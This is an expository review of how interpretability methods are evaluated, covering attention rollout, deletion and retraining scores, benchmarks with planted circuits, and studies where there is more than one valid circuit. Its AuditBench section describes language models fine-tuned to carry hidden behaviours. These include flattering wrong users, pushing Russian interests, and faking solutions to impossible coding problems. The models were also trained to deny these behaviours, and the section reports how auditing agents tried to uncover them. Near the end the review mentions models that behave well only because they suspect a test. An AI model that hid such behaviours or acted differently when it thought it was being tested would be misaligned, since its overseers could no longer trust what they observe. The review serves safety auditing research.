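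Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that Abnar and Zuidema compared rollout with only one other attribution method, raw attention. They also object that rollout gives the same map for every class, so it doesn't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

Their alternative keeps rollout's multiplication across layers but replaces the attention matrix. For each layer they compute

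Ā = I + average over heads of max(0, G × R)

where G is the gradient of the chosen class's output with respect to each attention weight, and R is a relevance score passed back through the network from that class. Both depend on the class, so a photograph of a dog and a cat gets a different map for each label. Setting negative products to zero removes evidence against the class.

The methods were tested on a vision transformer, which treats square patches of an image as tokens, using 50,000 photographs. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent, averaged over masking levels from 10% to 90% of the pixels.

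| Method | Highest-ranked pixels first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked pixels first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| GradCAM | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues, without G | 18.2 | 52.9 |
| Chefer and colleagues, full method | 17.0 | 54.2 |

The full method beats rollout by 3.0 points on one test and 1.1 points on the other. The class-specific gradient G accounts for only 1.2 of the 3.0 points on the first test, but without G the method would not beat rollout on the second. Gradients also helped in an earlier study on text. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed tokens until the predicted label changed, and rankings that combined attention with its gradient predicted importance better than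 attention alone.

Chefer and colleagues' method doesn't score better than rollout on every network. In *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, Jo, Jang and Park (2026) ran both methods on four sizes of vision transformer. Chefer and colleagues' method had better deletion and insertion scores on the three smaller ones. On the largest, rollout did better, with a deletion score of 0.564 against 0.609 and an insertion score of 0.694 against 0.632. Of the five methods they compared, Jo and colleagues' own had the best scores on the largest network and the worst on the smallest.

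### Should the method match the network?

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (May 2026) hypothesizes that one method might suit a network better than another because an explanation's faithfulness is limited by how far its calculation is from the way the network decides. A vision transformer's attention matrices carry information from the patches to the position that the classifier reads, so rollout uses matrices that take part in the decision. GradCAM reconstructs importance from gradients, which suits networks that keep a spatial grid of features up to the last layer.

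The researchers trained four networks to recognise nine patterns of defects on silicon wafers, three times each. Rollout on the vision transformer had an average deletion score of 0.211, where lower is better, while GradCAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on the other three networks. The transformer was the least accurate of the four, so better classification doesn't explain its lower score. Comparing scores across different networks is risky, but the researchers also tried other methods on the same transformer. GradCAM scored 0.492, and attention from the last layer alone scored 0.367. Rollout was clearly the better choice for this network on this test.

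Changing the test reversed the result. The next table shows deletion scores from single training runs, first with removed pixels set to zero, then with them blurred, and finally for networks detecting defects in photographs of manufactured products. The scores in brackets are for RISE, the random-mask method, which does not use information about the network's design and here used 4,000 masks per image.

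| Network and matched method | Wafers, zeroed | Wafers, blurred | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, rollout | 0.22 (0.09) | 0.69 | 0.77 (0.66) |
| Swin transformer, GradCAM | 0.44 (0.10) | 0.70 | 0.51 (0.71) |
| ResNet-18 with added attention, GradCAM | 0.49 (0.09) | 0.56 | 0.41 (0.89) |
| DenseNet-121, GradCAM | 0.54 (0.13) | 0.68 | 0.67 (0.94) |

With blurring, rollout fell from first place to third, scoring almost as badly as the worst method. The researchers think that blurring can partly rebuild a small defect from the pixels around it, which penalises a map that locates the defect precisely. On the photographs, rollout came last, although its maps overlapped the real defects more than the others did. That experiment also used pretrained networks, a two-way classification and a single run, so we can't tell from it which difference reversed the order.

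RISE is also a problem for the hypothesis, because it beat every matched method on the wafers without using the network's design. But it had an unfair advantage there, since it builds its maps by setting pixels to zero and observing the output, which is nearly the same procedure as the test. On the photographs, it lost to GradCAM on three of the four networks. The researchers therefore treat faithfulness as a property of the combination of network, method and way of removing features, and don't claim that matched methods are always best.

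### Rankings that don't carry over

These reversals also occur outside attention. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Meta-Rank, a benchmark for measuring how much rankings of methods depend on the test. It covers eight attribution methods, six convolutional networks and four image datasets, and removes either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels first. Duan and colleagues called two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation exceeded 0.8.

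| What they changed | Comparisons with a strong correlation |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Which pixels they removed first | 0 of 9 |

Two random rankings of eight methods would correlate this strongly only about once in a hundred comparisons, so the results carry over to some extent. But a method that does well on one network may do badly on another. Guided backpropagation was among the best methods for one network on ordinary photographs, but third from last for a network of the same design on pictures of food.

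Rankings from different stages of one network's training were very similar, which suggests that the disagreements between settings aren't just noise. Duan and colleagues combine all their settings into one leaderboard, with gradient times input first and Integrated Gradients second. This is a reasonable summary of average performance, but an auditor has one model and can learn little about it from the average, because the rankings differ between settings.

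### What removal does to the input

Removing features also damages the input. A photograph with blacked-out patches looks unlike anything in the training data, and nobody knows how the model ought to classify it. If the probability of "dog" falls after a program blackens the dog's ear, the ear may have mattered, or the black patch itself may have lowered the probability. Adding noise to internal activations in activation patching creates the same problem. The damage depends on which pixels are removed and what replaces them, so it may not affect every explanation's score equally.

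Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, tries to solve this by making damaged inputs normal. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, describe the procedure, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019:

1. Train a network and explain its prediction for every training and test image.
2. Remove the same share of pixels from each image, such as the 30% that the explanation ranks highest.
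3. Train a new network on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation.

The new network was trained on damaged images, so their strangeness should no longer lower its accuracy. But the explanations were about the original network. If an explanation correctly ranks "superb" first and that word is deleted from every review, the new network can learn to use "brilliant" and lose no accuracy. A version of Song and colleagues' counterexample shows that a wrong explanation can also score best. In it, the label always equals x₁ and x₂ is random. If the audited network mistakenly relies on x₂, a correct explanation ranks x₂ first. Removing x₂ leaves x₁, so the new network is perfectly accurate. The correct explanation therefore gets the worst possible score, while an explanation that always names x₁, regardless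 of the network, gets the best.

ROAR also favours blurry maps. Song and colleagues removed half the pixels from photographs of birds, choosing them at random. The retrained network was still right 71% of the time when the removed pixels were scattered, because it could use the neighbouring pixels, but accuracy fell to 28% when they formed one rectangle. By ROAR's standard the rectangle is far better, even though neither choice of pixels contains any information about a network.

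Real attribution maps benefit in the same way. When Song and colleagues blurred them with a standard filter, the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. It might still make a ranking more useful by removing noise, so this result alone isn't conclusive. But the random rectangle had no useful signal to recover, and the maps' smoothness before blurring accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR scores. ROAD, a variant of ROAR, fills the gaps with noisy mixtures of neighbouring pixels so that the shape of the removed area doesn't reveal the class. Blurring improved its scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

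A deletion score tests the deployed network, but on inputs unlike those it was trained on. ROAR avoids this problem by retraining on the altered inputs, which means it tests a different network. The auditor needs a result about the deployed network, so the deletion score is more relevant, provided the conclusion holds for more than one way of replacing the deleted features.

### Explanations built to win

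If a better score meant a better explanation, one could skip LIME and SHAP and search for the ranking with the best score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did this for a model related to BERT and trained on film-review sentences. Their program searches for the word ranking that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. It tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings, extends each by one word and repeats until every word is ranked.

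| Explanation | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Found by search | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 |
| Removing one word | 0.469 |
| Gradient length | 0.218 |
| Random ranking | 0.006 |

A quicker version that keeps only one partial ranking at a time still beat LIME and ran more than ten times faster. Zhou and Shah found little sign that the search exploits quirks of the score. The rankings also did well on most other scores, and they stayed ahead after the researchers randomly swapped many of the words' positions.

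Tests with planted words give less support for using deletion scores to pick the better explanation. When Zhou and Shah inserted a telltale sentence into every review, the searched rankings put 67% of its words at the top, compared with 70% for the gradient's length and 72% for LIME. When only positive reviews contained such a sentence, the searched rankings did best, with 92% against 77% for the gradient. The gradient's very poor score in the table is therefore a poor guide to how well it finds a planted sentence. In Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, the gradient was the best method.

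Zhou and Shah conclude more generally that every score implies a definition of the best explanation, and every explanation method implies a score on which it performs best. For example, no method can beat single-word removal on a score that measures how well a ranking matches the effects of removing single words. Abnar and Zuidema used a score of this kind as their main test of rollout. Choosing a score, like choosing a method, therefore means choosing which question the explanation should answer.

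Some scores don't measure anything useful. Zhou and Shah examined one that adds the words from least to most important and checks how steadily the output rises. The random ranking scored highest, at 0.599, and LIME lowest, at 0.342. This is probably because a good ranking leaves the output almost flat until the last few words are added, so small fluctuations determine most of the score.

### What a score can still rule out

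The best defence of deletion scores is that they can reject bad explanations even if they can't choose among good ones. On the wafers, removing pixels in random order gave a deletion score of 0.498 for the ResNet and 0.508 for the DenseNet. GradCAM scored 0.486 and 0.544, so its maps were about as useful as a random ordering. The ResNet maps support this conclusion, since GradCAM highlighted nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. Rollout did much better than random order on the vision transformer, scoring 0.221 against 0.480.

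Comparing an explanation with a random feature order is a more modest use of the deletion score. Removing features damages the input in either order, so if an explanation can't beat the random one, there is no evidence from this test that its top-ranked features matter more than others under that kind of removal. It may still do better under another kind. GradCAM on the ResNet had the best score of the four when the researchers blurred the wafers, though they didn't report a random baseline for blurring.

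For a fair comparison, a blurry map needs to be tested against an equally blurry random map, because Song and colleagues' rectangle would easily score better than scattered random pixels. A map can also score better than chance by outlining the object in the picture, without using any information from the network. Comparing the map with the output of a simple edge detector would reveal this.

Averages can also mislead when the dispute is about one prediction. Rollout's deletion scores on the wafers had a standard deviation of 0.233, larger than their mean of 0.211, so a method with a good average can still fail on a particular image. An auditor can score the conflicting explanations on the disputed input, along with a few hundred random rankings, then repeat the test with a different fill. The auditor has no reason to rely on an explanation that never beats the random rankings. If two explanations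 both beat them but their order reverses when the fill changes, the scores haven't shown that either is better.

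## Whether a network has one correct circuit to find

Using tests to choose between explanations makes sense only if one of them is right. Several input scores can be right at once because they measure different things. A circuit, by contrast, is a claim about which parts of a network carry out a behaviour, so one might expect each network to have only one correct circuit. This is easiest to check in a network whose mechanism somebody designed.

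### A program compiled into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler then works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. List the values that each variable can take.
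3. Turn each operation that treats tokens separately into an MLP block, and each operation that moves information between tokens into an attention head.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each one comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own place in the vector that the layers read from and write to.
6. Fill in the weight matrices.

One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The table shows its two variables for the input "x a c x".

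| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this token "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction of "x" so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled network represents each token with 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold the variables in the table. The first attention layer does nothing, and is there only because the architecture has to start with one. The first MLP layer fills in the first row of the table. The second attention layer attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones. This averages the first row up to that point, which gives the second row. The last MLP layer does nothing.

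The question of which components produced the final 1/2 has a definite answer here. One MLP layer and one attention head produced it, so a method that picks the first attention layer is wrong.

Compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a step that compresses the vector into fewer dimensions. A compressed network for sorting numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). It seems to have stored each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the compiled network had a separate dimension for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise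 treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method.

### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, get more natural weights by training a new network to contain a circuit that they specify in advance:

1. Assign each part of the circuit to a component of the new network.
2. Run the circuit and the network on the same input, but give one part, and the component assigned to it, the values they would have on another input. Penalise the network if its output differs from the circuit's.
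3. Do the same swap on a component with no assigned part, and penalise the network if its output changes.
4. Also train the network to give the right answers when nobody intervenes.

An earlier method lacked step 3. The networks it produced had the right circuit and gave the right answers, but other components still affected the output.

The collection has 86 small transformers. Eighty-five contain circuits from Tracr programs, and one contains a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks.

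The planted circuit may still not be the whole mechanism. Swapping or averaging the activations of components outside it has no effect, but setting them to zero does. Gupta and colleagues say this could mean the circuits are "not entirely true", or that zeroing is an unreliable test. Their training method allows for both. A component that outputs the same nonzero value on every input passes step 3, because swapping in its value from another input changes nothing, but the network may have come to depend on that constant, which zeroing removes.

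They then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. Each method scores the edges, which are the connections between components, and a good method scores the planted edges highest. ACDC, which intervenes on one edge at a time and drops those that hardly matter, did best. It was significantly better than three of the other methods:

- plain edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching each edge from a single gradient and did poorly;
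- subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can switch off;
- a version of subnetwork probing that switches off edges.

The fifth method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference between EAP-IG and ACDC and concluded that EAP-IG is as good. With 16 networks, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected, so that conclusion is too strong.

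They also argue that methods which fail on such simple networks won't work on large ones. That doesn't follow for plain attribution patching, which could fail on these networks because their gradients were very small, yet work elsewhere. The gradients may have been small because training continued until every intervention gave the right result.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods on language models with up to 8 billion parameters. One track tests methods that find circuits, and the other tests methods that find where a model stores a particular variable.

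The circuit track uses four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions. For a circuit C in a network N, let m be the logit difference between two competing answers, and let "empty" mean that every component has been patched. Then

faithfulness f(C) = [m(C) − m(empty)] / [m(N) − m(empty)]

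A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the network's preference between the answers. Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarise the curve in two ways:

CPR = area under f

CMD = area between f and 1

Suppose f rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to 10% of the network's edges, then stays at 1. CPR is then 0.95 and CMD is 0.05. If a circuit leaves out components that favour the wrong answer, f can exceed 1. That improves CPR, which measures performance, but worsens CMD, which measures how closely the circuit matches the network.

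None of this requires knowing the true circuit. Only one model in the track has a known circuit, a small transformer trained as in InterpBench to contain an indirect-object circuit. For this model, the table gives the chance that a method scores a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. The other columns give CMD, where lower is better.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
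|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| The same, patching in average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
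| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Mueller and colleagues rate EAP-IG with averaging over inputs as the best method over all models and tasks. Information flow routes is a method without interventions that keeps an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. It found the planted circuit's edges as well as EAP-IG did, though its circuits on Qwen's indirect-object task were hardly more faithful than random ones. Patching in average activations raised attribution patching's score on the planted circuit but made its GPT-2 circuits much less faithful. These comparisons mix different networks, so they don't prove that faithfulness is a bad guide to the true circuit. But they give no reason to assume that the method with the most faithful circuits is also the best at finding true ones.

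Exact patching's results are the most surprising, because it measures each edge's effect directly and did best on GPT-2, yet it did worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues note that they had to run it on fewer examples, and that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Using too few examples would normally move the score towards 0.5, not below it, so the second explanation seems likelier, but one small network isn't enough evidence to be sure.

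The other track starts from a guess about the model's algorithm. In two-digit addition, the guess is that the model stores whether to carry a one. To test a proposed location, a program runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the activation at that location with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the location holds the carry, the model's answer should change from 42 to 32.

Distributed alignment search, which uses the guessed algorithm to learn directions in activation space, did best overall. For multiple-choice questions, it found a variable for the position of the right answer, and 91% to 100% of swaps worked in the best layer. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. For the carry, the best figure was 65% in Llama-3.1, and results in Gemma-2 were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may not have a carry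 variable, or may store it in a form that the methods can't detect. No task in this track has a known answer, so we can't tell from a low score whether the method is bad or the guessed algorithm is wrong.

### Many perfect explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether the tests researchers apply to circuits can single out one explanation even in principle. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that is valid under fixed standards. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values.

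An explanation in their sense has two parts, an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but differ in either part. A description of single neurons and a description of whole layers don't conflict, because they simplify the network differently.

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This is small enough to try every possible circuit:

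- They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.
- For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate. The readings had to be consistent, meaning that each gate's inputs determine its output. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent readings, or about 45,500 in total.
- Working in the other direction, they started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that responded to swaps exactly as the algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

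In another of their networks, one circuit can be read in several ways. Its last hidden layer has two neurons, p and q, and the reader has to choose a cut-off above which each counts as 1. The activation of q is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when they differ. With a cut-off of 0.777, q therefore means "not both 1", and with a cut-off of 0.987 it means "the inputs differ". The meaning of p also depends on the cut-off.

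| Reading | p is 1 when | q is 1 when | The output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | the inputs are equal | the inputs are not both 1 | reverses p |
| Another | both inputs are 1 | the inputs differ | copies q |

Both readings fit all four possible inputs, but the answer comes through p in one and through q in the other. Altogether, this circuit had 24 readings.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

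These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. A circuit and the same circuit with one unnecessary neuron count as two, although few people would call them rival theories. But p and q really do conflict, and choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't resolve that, because both are readings of the same circuit.

### Circuits that change with the examples

Researchers usually look for a circuit by averaging scores over many prompts, so different sets of prompts can also produce conflicting circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tests how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. The researchers drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, and repeated the entire search on each. They also paraphrased prompts, varied the noise used to corrupt them, and changed settings such as whether scores were combined by mean or median. They measured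 overlap as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, so two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33. In GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, circuits were highly unstable under nearly all of these changes.

Some of this is estimation error. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of it to the formula in EAP-IG, which multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the path between two inputs. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

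EAP-IG score = total change × average gradient

CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient × change in that step)

Suppose an activation stays constant during one step, where the gradient is 4, and rises by 1 during the next, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1 × 2 = 2. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and adds the results, which gives 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. CEAP's answer is more sensible because the output doesn't respond to the activation during the step when the activation changes. When Wu and colleagues searched for circuits using different random samples of the same prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

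Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 small had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The prompts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They found a similar dependence on templates in two other tasks and in another small model, Pythia-160M. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different phrasings, so a search for a single verb-agreement circuit rests on a false assumption. Training models to use fewer connections didn't clearly solve the problem.

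In some conflicts, both circuits are right, each for a different group of prompts. An average over both groups may not accurately describe either one. Patching the model on only the disputed prediction avoids this problem.

Wu and colleagues also show that some alarming faithfulness scores are harmless. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it becomes extreme when the model's response is small. If the model's output shifts by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.84, the ratio is 1.05. If the shifts are 0.01 and 0.05, the gap is still 0.04, but the ratio is 5.

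### What a stability certificate guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to keep only the stable parts of a circuit. Their procedure works with any circuit-finding method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and find a circuit from the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often each component appears.
3. Include a component if its estimated probability of appearing is reliably above a threshold τ, exclude it if its probability of being absent is, and otherwise abstain.
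4. Build the circuit from the included components only.

The guarantee covers up to r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example, and r is the largest whole number that is at most

log(1.5 − τ) / log p

The formula holds because all r changed examples are deleted with probability pʳ, and in those runs the change has no effect. The change can therefore lower a component's probability of appearing by at most 1 − pʳ. If the component's probability started above τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ.

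For image classifiers, the default settings are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give log 0.55 / log 0.6 ≈ 1.17, so r = 1 and the certificate covers a change to a single example. Deleting 99% of the examples each time would raise r to 59, but this requires a large dataset. Anani and colleagues say the decision about each certified component does not change within this range. But the argument above shows only that the component keeps a majority, so a new run on the changed dataset might abstain on it.

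In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were as accurate as the uncertified ones on three tasks and had 38% to 75% fewer edges. For photographs, the researchers found a separate circuit for each class and tested it on images of that class. Certified circuits were right 95% of the time, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the whole network. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the whole network 7%.

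Anani and colleagues present this as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept better. They may, but a circuit that classifies an image correctly when the network gets it wrong doesn't explain the network's answer. The test is also lenient, because a circuit that called every image a crocodile would get a perfect score on crocodiles. For the class "digital watch", certification dropped neurons that respond to hands and wrists. That helps someone who wants a cleaner watch detector, but an auditor looking for irrelevant cues would want to know about those neurons. A stable circuit can also be wrong, since a method that makes the same mistake on every sample would still produce a stable circuit.

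### Would stricter tests leave one explanation?

Some of the ambiguity comes from weak tests. In the earlier toy network, where b takes over when a is removed, either unit alone is a perfect circuit for the input (1, 1) by the standard Méloux and colleagues applied to XOR. But running each circuit in isolation doesn't show that the intact network used only a.

The two readings of the XOR circuit also imply different outputs when the network runs on the input (0, 1) but q is given its value from (1, 1). The output should stay at 1 if it reverses p and fall to 0 if it copies q, so one run would refute at least one of the readings. Méloux and colleagues used swaps of this kind to test 56 formulas for XOR in that same network, and only four matched perfectly.

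That still leaves four candidates, and Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out. Step 3 of the InterpBench training applies a similar requirement, and it exposed influences that the looser method had missed. But zeroing a component still gave a different result from swapping it, so a researcher has to decide which interventions count. There is no agreed standard for that decision. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving.

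Another reply is that results from networks with a handful of neurons are weak evidence about language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale but think someone would have to show why. In their experiments, larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates. Language models are both large and trained on many tasks, so these results don't show whether they would have more explanations or fewer.

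They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. Joining any of these to the complete first part of the network gives a perfect circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many. But these circuits differ only within a few layers of three neurons each, so this is weak evidence about large networks. The results on verb agreement come from real language models, but they show different circuits for different prompts, not many circuits for the same prompt.

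Another view is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different underlying quantities but give identical predictions about the same motion, so physicists don't need to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view of circuits, in which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control what the network does.

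This is reasonable for rival explanations that agree about every intervention that matters. The readings of p and q disagree about some of them, so at least one would mislead an engineer who used it to change the network. Evidence that an explanation is useful also has to cover the inputs in question. Wu and colleagues warn that someone who adjusts a circuit to change how a model performs a task can't reliably predict the effect on prompts with an unfamiliar template.

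## Whether results on planted behaviour carry over to natural behaviour

Choosing a method by its record on planted mechanisms makes sense only if success there predicts success on natural behaviour. The two most directly relevant studies, both from 2026, test tools for explaining a model's general behaviour, such as a habit of flattering users, rather than heatmaps for a single input, so they apply to a dispute like the one over "eastwood" only by analogy.

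### Fourteen planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B (trained them further on a small set of examples). Each copy had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with documents that describe it or with conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models, in a milder or a stronger form, not to admit the behaviour when asked. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and strength.

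A second language model acted as the auditor. It chatted with the target, sometimes with one extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool had another model write the openings of many texts, which the target continued as plain text instead of replying as a chatbot. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without access to the target's internals.

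Five other tools read or altered the internals. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the others work as follows:

- The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words they would produce if the network stopped there.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Two kinds of steering add a fixed vector to the activations while the model writes, one meant to make it more honest and the other to make it confess.

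The table gives the average change in the agent's success rate with these five tools, compared with chat alone.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Milder training against disclosure | Stronger training against disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

So a tool's results didn't carry over even from one way of planting a behaviour to another. Tools also varied widely around the average. Activation oracles and the confession steering helped most, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little on any kind of model. Honesty steering cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent pursued them.

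The best tool's result also depends on how the behaviour was planted. Its gains came mostly from models trained on documents, where it reached 86.6% after the milder training. The tool prompts a model for plain text, and this works well on a model that learned its behaviour from plain text, perhaps because the model reproduces something like its training documents. A behaviour that arose by accident may not come from such documents.

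Some failures happened because the agent didn't make use of what its tools found. In models that fake solutions to impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the answer, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and a more capable agent might narrow it.

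### Behaviour found in ordinary use

*Would this change your answer?* starts from behaviour that nobody planted. Its pipeline, CHIVE (August 2026), runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigating agent picks out unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt and reruns the model to see which edits change that behaviour.

In one case a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which returns

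floor(random × max) + min

where "random" is at least 0 and below 1. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part is a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. The agent then renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone. The error appeared in 1 of 30 answers. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" didn't. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

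The researchers built a test from such experiments. Each item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15, and they left out everything in between. For example, renaming the parameters moved the rate from 87% to 3%, so the claim about that edit counts as true. The gap between the thresholds guards against chance. With 30 answers per prompt, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 13 points, so chance could easily produce a measured change of 15 points but almost certainly not one of 50.

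The false claims are plausible because each was a hypothesis that the investigating agent had chosen to test. For example, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. It kept recommending models of the same kind even when the prompt added that the chatbot must answer in natural language, so the plausible claim that this addition would correct the mistake is false.

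### Three tools that gave no improvement

The researchers then showed another agent the original conversation and one claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also use a tool up to five times. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary English. The researchers say all three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviour, though Sheshadri and colleagues' results for sparse autoencoders were weak.

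The table shows the chance that an agent rated a random true claim about Gemma above a random false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

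No tool helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers got the same result with a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B, and with more tool calls per claim. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

CHIVE excludes activation patching and steering because the correct answer to each claim is the result of an intervention. An agent that could alter the prompt or the activations could more or less run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether interventions should settle conflicts between explanations.

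CHIVE's result also covers only behaviour whose cause someone can find by editing the prompt. An auditor can study that behaviour by running the edit instead of using the tools, an approach the theoretical case for direct queries supports. Tools that read activations would be most valuable where no such edit exists, such as when deciding whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. The result is only indirect evidence that the tools would do badly in those cases.

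### Traces of narrow training

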